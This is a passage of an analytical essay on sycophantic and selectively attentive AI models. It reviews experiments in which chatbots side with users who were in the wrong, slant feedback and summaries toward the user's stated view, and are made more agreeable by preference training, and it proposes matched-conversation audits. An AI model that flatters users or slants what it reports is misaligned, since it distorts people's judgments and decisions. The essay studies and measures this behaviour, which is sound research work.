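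Some of the test messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The comparison figure for humans is 0% only because of how the posts were chosen.

They then asked 800 people to discuss a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who had heard the endorsements felt about one point more in the right than the other group, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right.

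This is good evidence that a model's response can change how people judge their own conduct, but the disapproving chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people feel worse about what they had done. A neutral chatbot would have helped separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often read "neutral" replies as agreement.

A system meant only to draw out views faces a serious difficulty, because its replies can accept a user's view without stating an opinion. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave the example of a user who says what she thinks and asks what to do. A model that goes straight to suggestions has accepted her view of the situation. Suppose a man writes, "My sister was out of line at the wedding. How do I tell her?" A Rogerian reply such as "What would you most like her to understand?" offers no opinion, but it takes for granted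 that the sister was out of line.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments that included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without openly agreeing or disagreeing. This avoids silently accepting the user's account by adding perspectives she hadn't raised, which Rogers would have called directing her. A chatbot could avoid having to choose what to add by staying within what the user has said, but it would then risk endorsing it.

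A friendly tone seems to matter less than which side the model takes. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Replacing a sycophantic assistant's warm phrases with neutral ones would therefore probably leave most of its influence in place.

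Sycophantic replies also had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants weren't randomly assigned to hold this belief, so some other difference between them may explain the larger effect. But participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, and an assistant that promises to keep its opinions out of the conversation may well encourage that impression.

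### How people's approval trains a model to agree

Developers usually train assistants partly on people's choices of the better of two replies to the same message. A second model learns to score replies in a way that predicts these choices, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. This is reinforcement in the same sense as in Rogers' sessions, but it changes the listener's behavior rather than the client's.

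A small preference for agreement can grow during this process. Suppose people choose an agreeing reply over an equally good neutral one 55% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the agreeing reply scores higher by

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20.$$

A common training method raises the score while holding the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, with a number $\beta$ that sets how strongly it is held. If $p_0$ is how often the assistant agreed before training and $p$ is how often it agrees afterwards, the best solution is

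$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that used to agree half the time will agree 88% of the time. Training can therefore make an assistant sycophantic without anyone intending it, although real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, and developers can counteract the effect by rewarding honest disagreement.

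People seem to approve of agreement more than criticism. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones, and said they were more likely to come back. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one with no special instructions. In policy discussions, people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

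But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people considered an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Users' approval may therefore push developers only toward the moderate amount of agreement that current models already show.

### Favouring a side and favouring the user

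An assistant can be selective by favouring the same side of a question with every user, or by favouring the view each user already holds. Suppose 100 people discuss with an assistant whether their town should close its main street to cars. Half support the closure and half oppose it, but each person makes ten remarks in favour and ten against. Assistant A follows up 70% of the remarks in favour and 30% of those against. Assistant B follows up 70% of the remarks that fit the user's own view and 30% of the rest.

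| | Follow-ups with each supporter | Follow-ups with each opponent | Total across 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 7 for, 3 against | 7 for, 3 against | 700 for, 300 against |
| Assistant B | 7 for, 3 against | 3 for, 7 against | 500 for, 500 against |

A council that checked only the totals would detect a problem with assistant A but not with assistant B, even though every one of B's users had a one-sided conversation. If follow-ups work as King's reflections did with his students, supporters of closing the street will have talked more about its benefits, and opponents more about its drawbacks.

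The two assistants need different remedies. With assistant A, a developer should look for whatever makes it favour closing the street, perhaps a phrase in its instructions or a slant in the text it learned from. Training it to agree with users less would not remove that bias. With assistant B, the problem is how it uses the person's opinion, so it might help to have it ask for reasons on both sides before the person says which she prefers. Telling it to give both sides equal attention across its conversations as a whole would not help, because it already does so.

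Naveed and Fain's tests of the ordinary version of their model show the second pattern. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the one that fitted the user's stated view between 72% and 80% of the time. A model that ignored the user's view would average 50%. Naveed and Fain also asked the model for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work. When the user said he really liked the piece, the feedback was more positive than without that remark in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. When he said he really disliked it, the feedback was more positive in only 2%.

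In another test, the model received 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each party. In 25% of cases, it told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 63% of cases, and the version told to prioritise accuracy did so in 19%. An assistant that consistently favoured one party would have backed the same person both times. These figures may overstate how much the model sides with the user, because a model reluctant to blame anyone would also clear both parties, regardless of who was asking.

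### Chatbots that favour quitting

Motivational-interviewing chatbots favour one side by design. Kumar and colleagues state that MIBot is meant to move undecided smokers toward quitting. The version they describe asks what the smoker likes about smoking, what he dislikes, what he would like to change about his "smoking addiction", what his life will look like once he has changed it, and what step he needs to take. Only the first question invites him to defend smoking, and the third presupposes that he is addicted and wants something to be different.

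These questions may account for much of the increase in smokers' confidence. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brown and others, who compared four versions of MIBot. Three answered each reply with a reflection written by a language model, while the fourth just said "thank you". A week later, smokers in all four groups were more confident that they could quit, with no significant differences between the groups. The questions could have caused the increase, but so could joining a study about quitting or rating their own confidence for the third time.

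One version with reflections was the only one that also significantly increased how important quitting seemed and how ready people felt. It asked extra questions too, so the reflections may not have caused these increases. Two groups can also change by fairly similar amounts even when only one of the changes is statistically significant. In a separate study that Kumar and colleagues cite, He and others found that a motivational-interviewing chatbot and a neutral, affirming one both increased smokers' motivation to quit, again with no significant difference between them.

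Kumar and colleagues tested the quality of reflections written by GPT-4. They had it write 150 reflections that linked a smoker's latest answer to something he had said earlier, and three raters found 88% of them acceptable. Raters could easily accept a reflection that picks out only a smoker's complaints if the chatbot is meant to help him quit, so a high score doesn't show that the reflections were even-handed.

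Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, built TAMI, a chatbot for smokers that is programmed to give contingent responses. Motivational interviewing recommends such responses, which Rogers tried to avoid. They used smokers' Facebook and Reddit posts and more than 450 session transcripts to help TAMI recognise change talk. Decision trees then select its replies based on what it recognises. A developer could inspect the trees to see which kinds of remark get which reply, as one could with ELIZA's keywords.

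The paper's evidence about TAMI so far comes from interviews with three smokers during the chatbot's design and nine who had used it. The first three wanted encouragement that wasn't too "pushy". Such interviews can show whether people would put up with a chatbot, but not whether its choices changed anyone's mind.

*Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a typed interview with no preferred outcome, though the interviewer was a person rather than an AI. The researchers recruited 150 students who had mixed feelings about how much cannabis they used, or about not using it, and randomly assigned them to talk with an interviewer face to face or exchange instant messages with one in the next room. Interviewers in both groups followed the same script, which had as many questions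 about the benefits of cannabis as about its drawbacks.

Students said more face to face than in typed interviews. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant difference between the two formats in the total amounts of change talk and sustain talk, although the difference in sustain talk was borderline. A typed interview can therefore draw out both sides of a question, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a chatbot to do the same. How strongly students committed themselves to changing did not predict their cannabis use two months later.

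But Llanes and colleagues coded what the students said, not how the interviewers replied. An interviewer could have asked every question on the balanced script and still reflected the drawbacks more readily than the benefits. Every student was interviewed, so the trial also can't show whether the interview changed how much cannabis they used.

### Do selective replies change what people think or choose?

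In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with an AI assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The assistant favoured that side whoever was using it, but it supplied people with words instead of selecting from theirs.

A model can also strengthen a belief without praise, by giving the user only information that fits it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people tried to discover a rule behind number sequences with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess. People using either chatbot were less likely to find the rule, and more confident in their guesses, than people shown random sequences that fitted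 the true rule.

The mathematics explains why even a sensible person can be misled. Suppose the true rule allows 40 sequences, and a user suspects a narrower rule that allows only 10 of them. She thinks that the two rules are equally likely. The chatbot shows her three sequences, all chosen from her 10. If she takes them for a random sample, each one is four times as likely under her narrow rule, since a particular sequence has a chance of 1 in 10 there and 1 in 40 under the true one. After three, the odds are

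$$\left(\frac{1/10}{1/40}\right)^3 = 64 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the wrong rule. Three sequences that really were random would all have fitted her guess only one time in 64. The teacher who wonders whether to leave her job could make the same mistake with her summary. If she takes its three points for a fair sample of everything she said, and all three are complaints, she will think that she is unhappier than she is.

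Conlon and Schwardmann measured how selective a chatbot was and whether it changed people's decisions. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much to invest in a fund. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, to talk to one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning, or to have no conversation. Another language model checked each conversation against a list of arguments for each side.

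Conlon and Schwardmann write that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Their figures imply a difference of about half that, because the 29 points are the sum of the differences for people leaning one way and people leaning the other. The table gives the average chance of each kind of argument, calculated from their regression, and the effect on the gap between the two groups' choices. That gap was about one standard deviation without a chatbot.

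| Chatbot | Supporting arguments raised | Opposing arguments raised | Change in the gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 26% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic | 45% | 15% | −0.03 (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the groups apart. The most likely explanation is that people had already thought of most of the arguments for their own side, so they learned more from the opposing arguments, even though there were fewer of them. Selectivity still made a difference, because the gap hardly narrowed when the chatbot raised fewer opposing arguments.

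The ordinary chatbot also influenced people's views, moving each group about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the other. That is welcome when a question has a right answer, and people's errors on such questions did shrink. But if someone wanted help working out how generous she wished to be and ended up giving less, the chatbot influenced her as surely as if it had flattered her into giving more.

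Naveed and Fain measured opinions before and after 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with a model. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the version of the model made no significant difference to how often. But compared with the ordinary version, the one told to put accuracy first moved people about 0.36 points toward disagreeing with the proposals. All three proposals called for change, so an assistant that tests every claim a user makes may favour leaving things as they are, particularly if most users start out in favour of the proposals. Naveed and Fain measured how much the model agreed with users on separate test questions, so they can't connect a change of opinion to the replies that came before it.

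Results on politics are also mixed. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that standard models did not change attitudes to four divisive political issues, but models set up to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

Of the studies described here, only Conlon and Schwardmann's measured, in the same conversations, both whether replies depended on the user's leaning and whether her decision changed. The number-sequence experiments come close, but they concerned guesses with a right answer. Cheng and colleagues decided in advance which side each chatbot would take and measured how people's judgments differed. The MIBot and cannabis studies followed what happened to people afterwards but did not check whether the replies favoured some of their remarks over others.

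None of the studies of AI interviewers or counseling chatbots measured both. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot also talked more than it listened, writing about 160 words in an average conversation while the person it was advising wrote about 80.

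## Testing an AI system's claim only to draw out views

Truax could compare Rogers' replies to one client's clear and vague statements, but he couldn't have the client make the same statement again in different circumstances. A researcher studying an AI system can start a fresh conversation and repeat every message, changing only the sentence in which the user says which way he is leaning. If the assistant then asks about different things, the difference can't be due to the user's recovery or growing clarity.

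### Matched conversations

Suppose a father is wondering whether his daughter's school should ban phones. The researcher writes eight remarks for him, four in favour of a ban and four against. One remark in favour is that his daughter talked more at dinner the week her phone broke, and one against is that she uses her phone to tell him when the bus is late. In one version of the script he says he leans toward a ban, in another he says he leans against it, and in a third he doesn't say which way he leans. Everything else stays the same, including his request that the assistant help him think it through without giving its opinion. The researcher then writes similar scripts on many other topics.

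She also runs some scripts twice without changing anything. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so she needs to know how much the replies differ when the script is the same. She uses one version of the model throughout and turns off any memory of earlier conversations.

The father's second message is hard to write in advance, because a real person would answer whatever the assistant had just asked. If the assistant asks about the bus and he talks about dinner, the conversation stops making sense. A second model could play the father, but it might talk differently when playing an opponent of the ban, and the conversations would no longer match. A cleaner method is to give the assistant the same transcript up to some point, including the same earlier replies, and compare only what it writes next. This misses preferences that build up over a conversation, so the researcher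 would also want some full-length conversations.

Someone then removes phrases such as "since you favour a ban" from the replies. Coders who don't know the father's leaning record which of his remarks each reply asks about and which reasons each summary keeps. Other coders see only the assistant's words and rate their warmth. No coder judges both the remark and the reply, which removes much of the halo problem in Truax's study.

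The coders should score acknowledging a remark separately from following it up. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Similarly, a listener who tells one father "That makes sense" and asks another what dinner was like that week is polite to both but invites only the second to say more.

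### A gap of 15 points

Suppose the researcher runs 200 conversations in which the father leans toward a ban and 200 in which he leans against it. All of them contain the remark about dinner and end with a summary. The summaries keep the remark in 80% of the conversations with supporters and 65% of those with opponents. The standard error of this 15-point gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.044,$$

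so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, and the remark itself can't explain the gap because its wording never changed.

The assistant may be keeping reasons that fit the user's leaning, or it may be writing fuller summaries for supporters of a ban. The remark about the bus, which counts against a ban, can help distinguish the two. If the assistant includes the remark more often in summaries for opponents, it is favouring whatever the user already thinks. If it includes the remark more often for supporters, it is giving them fuller summaries in general.

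Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of keeping each reason that fits the father's leaning and a 65% chance of keeping each of the others. On average, it will keep 3.2 of the four reasons on his side and 2.6 of the four on the other, so an evenly divided list becomes a 55–45 list. If it keeps or drops each reason independently, his side will have more reasons in 54% of the summaries and the other side in 18%. He couldn't detect this from the one summary he sees.

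The interval of 6 to 24 points assumes 400 independent conversations. If the 200 on each side were ten reruns each of 20 scripts, and reruns of the same script had a correlation of 0.2, each side would provide only as much information as about 71 independent conversations. The interval could then widen to about 1 to 29 points, so new topics add more information than extra reruns.

Showing that an assistant treats both groups alike takes more conversations than detecting a gap this large. If both groups' summaries had kept the remark about 72% of the time, 200 conversations per group would still be consistent with a true gap of nearly 9 points in either direction. Reducing that to 5 points would take just over 600 per group, which is easy with software.

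### Testing whether the difference changes views

Matched conversations can show that replies depend on the user's view, but not that the replies change it. Testing whether they do requires a randomized trial with undecided people. Some would talk to the assistant as it is, and others to a version adjusted to follow up on and summarize both sides at equal rates. Everyone would give their view before the conversation, straight afterwards and a month later. The analyst should measure movement toward or away from each person's initial leaning, because opposite movements could cancel out in the group's average.

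The researcher could also set the share of reasons that the summaries keep herself. One group's summaries could keep 80% of the reasons on one side and 65% on the other, while another group's keep 95% and 50%. The experiments on murmurs and reflection never tested slight preferences like these.

A trial like this needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is about how far the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved each group. The number falls to about 565 if the analyst adjusts for first answers that correlate at 0.8 with the later ones. It therefore makes sense to run the cheaper matched conversations first and test on people only the differences they reveal.

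At the end, the researcher could show people which of their reasons the assistant had left out and ask whether they still held their view. This would test whether the assistant was "non-directive" in the sense that depends on whether the speaker would reject the result.

### The companies' tests of political bias

The nearest existing audits are tests of political bias that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst score was 0.138. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, particularly those with a strong liberal slant.

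OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias, but most people aren't asking about politics. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of those replies.

The five questions on a topic differ in content as well as in the user's stance. On motherhood, the neutral question is whether young mothers are happy, while the charged conservative one is why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. These questions need different answers no matter who asks them, so a difference in score may come partly from the question itself.

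Two of the faults the grader checks for are relevant to listening: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting his words in scare quotes, and repeating his political stance in stronger language. A reflection could easily do the second. Rogers arguably did so, outside politics, when he put Gloria's case for honesty more forcefully than she had. But the grader doesn't record which of the user's reasons a reply takes up.

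Anthropic's test, reported in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is closer to a matched audit. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair made from opposing political perspectives. Its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded how evenly each model had helped the two sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considered the top four about equally even-handed.

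An assistant that told all users what they wanted to hear could score 100% on this measure, since it would help both sides equally well. Anthropic also measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, which would catch some of this. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the requests were for persuasive writing, which should be one-sided if the user wants it to be, but the father in the phone example hasn't asked for a one-sided summary.

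Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. But two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Models may also share errors, as Truax's five psychotherapists may have. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. The study measured people's perceptions, so it doesn't contradict the companies' results, but it is a good reason to recruit coders from both sides of a dispute.

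Anthropic and OpenAI both tested how models answer. Anthropic notes that its evaluation covers only one response to one short prompt, and OpenAI's grader also scores individual responses. Neither test measures how a model listens, such as which of a user's remarks it asks about over a conversation or which ones it keeps in a summary.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026, is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "human agency" as one of five core values. OpenAI also wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Choosing what to follow up is usually such a situation, because a user who asks an assistant to withhold its opinions hasn't told it which of his remarks to ask about.

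CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions, though OpenAI admits that current models don't fully reflect the guidelines. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains the default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based only on its guess about what they want to hear.

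Matched conversations can test that rule directly, because it concerns what a reply depends on. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, OpenAI said it wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". That promise is harder to test because, like recent definitions of non-directive therapy, it refers to a purpose, and an assistant can keep 80% of some reasons and 65% of others without having any such purpose.

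The new Spec may not help much with such cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

Anthropic published its equivalent, a long document, in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, the company says it wants Claude by default to be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach" to political and social topics. It also tells Claude never to try to create a false impression through "selective emphasis", a rule that can apply to summaries.

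Anthropic allows Claude some choice of emphasis. If a man whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether he could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't necessarily tell him that nothing could have been done. But it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight, and that his grief reflects how much he cared. The choice of emphasis shouldn't leave him believing something false. A summary that drops more of the reasons against the father's leaning than the reasons for it fails this standard if he takes it for a fair account of what he said.

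Anthropic considers it "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude tries to influence someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out. This is a sensible test for deliberate influence, but a model can't apply it to a 15-point gap it hasn't detected.

Companies that build products on Claude can also change its political defaults, within limits. An audit of the general assistant therefore doesn't show whether a particular AI interviewer only draws out people's views. That interviewer needs to be tested with its own instructions.

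### What to do if an assistant fails

If an audit finds the 15-point gap, the developer could stop claiming that the assistant only draws out views, and tell users that it tends to ask more about reasons that fit their leaning. This is honest and easy, but an influence can still work when people know about it, as the reinforcement in Linneman's experiment apparently did. The father also wouldn't learn from a general warning which of his reasons are missing.

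A more specific disclosure would help the father more. Infobae describes an example from the new Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. An assistant could similarly list the reasons it had left out of a summary, and the father could put them back. He would find it much harder to undo the effect of an hour of questions about one side.

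Another option is to have the assistant follow up opposed views equally often and with equal warmth. Software can do this more consistently than a counselor trying to stay in equipoise, since it can choose at random which remark to follow up. This is probably the best option for AI interviewers, because readers of the results can't easily correct for questions the interviewer never asked.

But equal warmth toward every view is a value choice. Most people wouldn't want an assistant to respond as warmly to a father's reasons for hitting his daughter as to his reasons for not hitting her. Anthropic asks for multiple perspectives only on questions without an empirical or moral consensus, so somebody has to decide which questions those are. Anthropic concedes that its approach to Claude's ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

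Developers also have to decide what to make equal. If the father gives six reasons for a ban and two against, an assistant that asks three questions about each side gives them equal numbers of questions, but it asks three times as many questions per reason against the ban. Anthropic points out that the more aspects of even-handedness a test includes, the less likely any model is to pass. If a developer trains an assistant to ask equal numbers of questions, the questions about each side may still differ in tone, so an auditor should keep some measures secret from the developer.

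The assistant could instead state its opinion openly, so that the father can allow for its bias when it asks questions, as he would with a friend who hates phones. The main objection is that he may adopt the opinion instead. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people, and by default not to share personal opinions on contested political topics.

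Even a user who tries to correct for the assistant's stated opinion would know only which way it leans, not how strongly this affects its questions. The opinion also wouldn't help much if the assistant is sycophantic and favours whatever each user already thinks. It might tell one father that it supports a ban and another that it opposes one. Each would think he had learned about the assistant's bias, when he had only heard his own view repeated.
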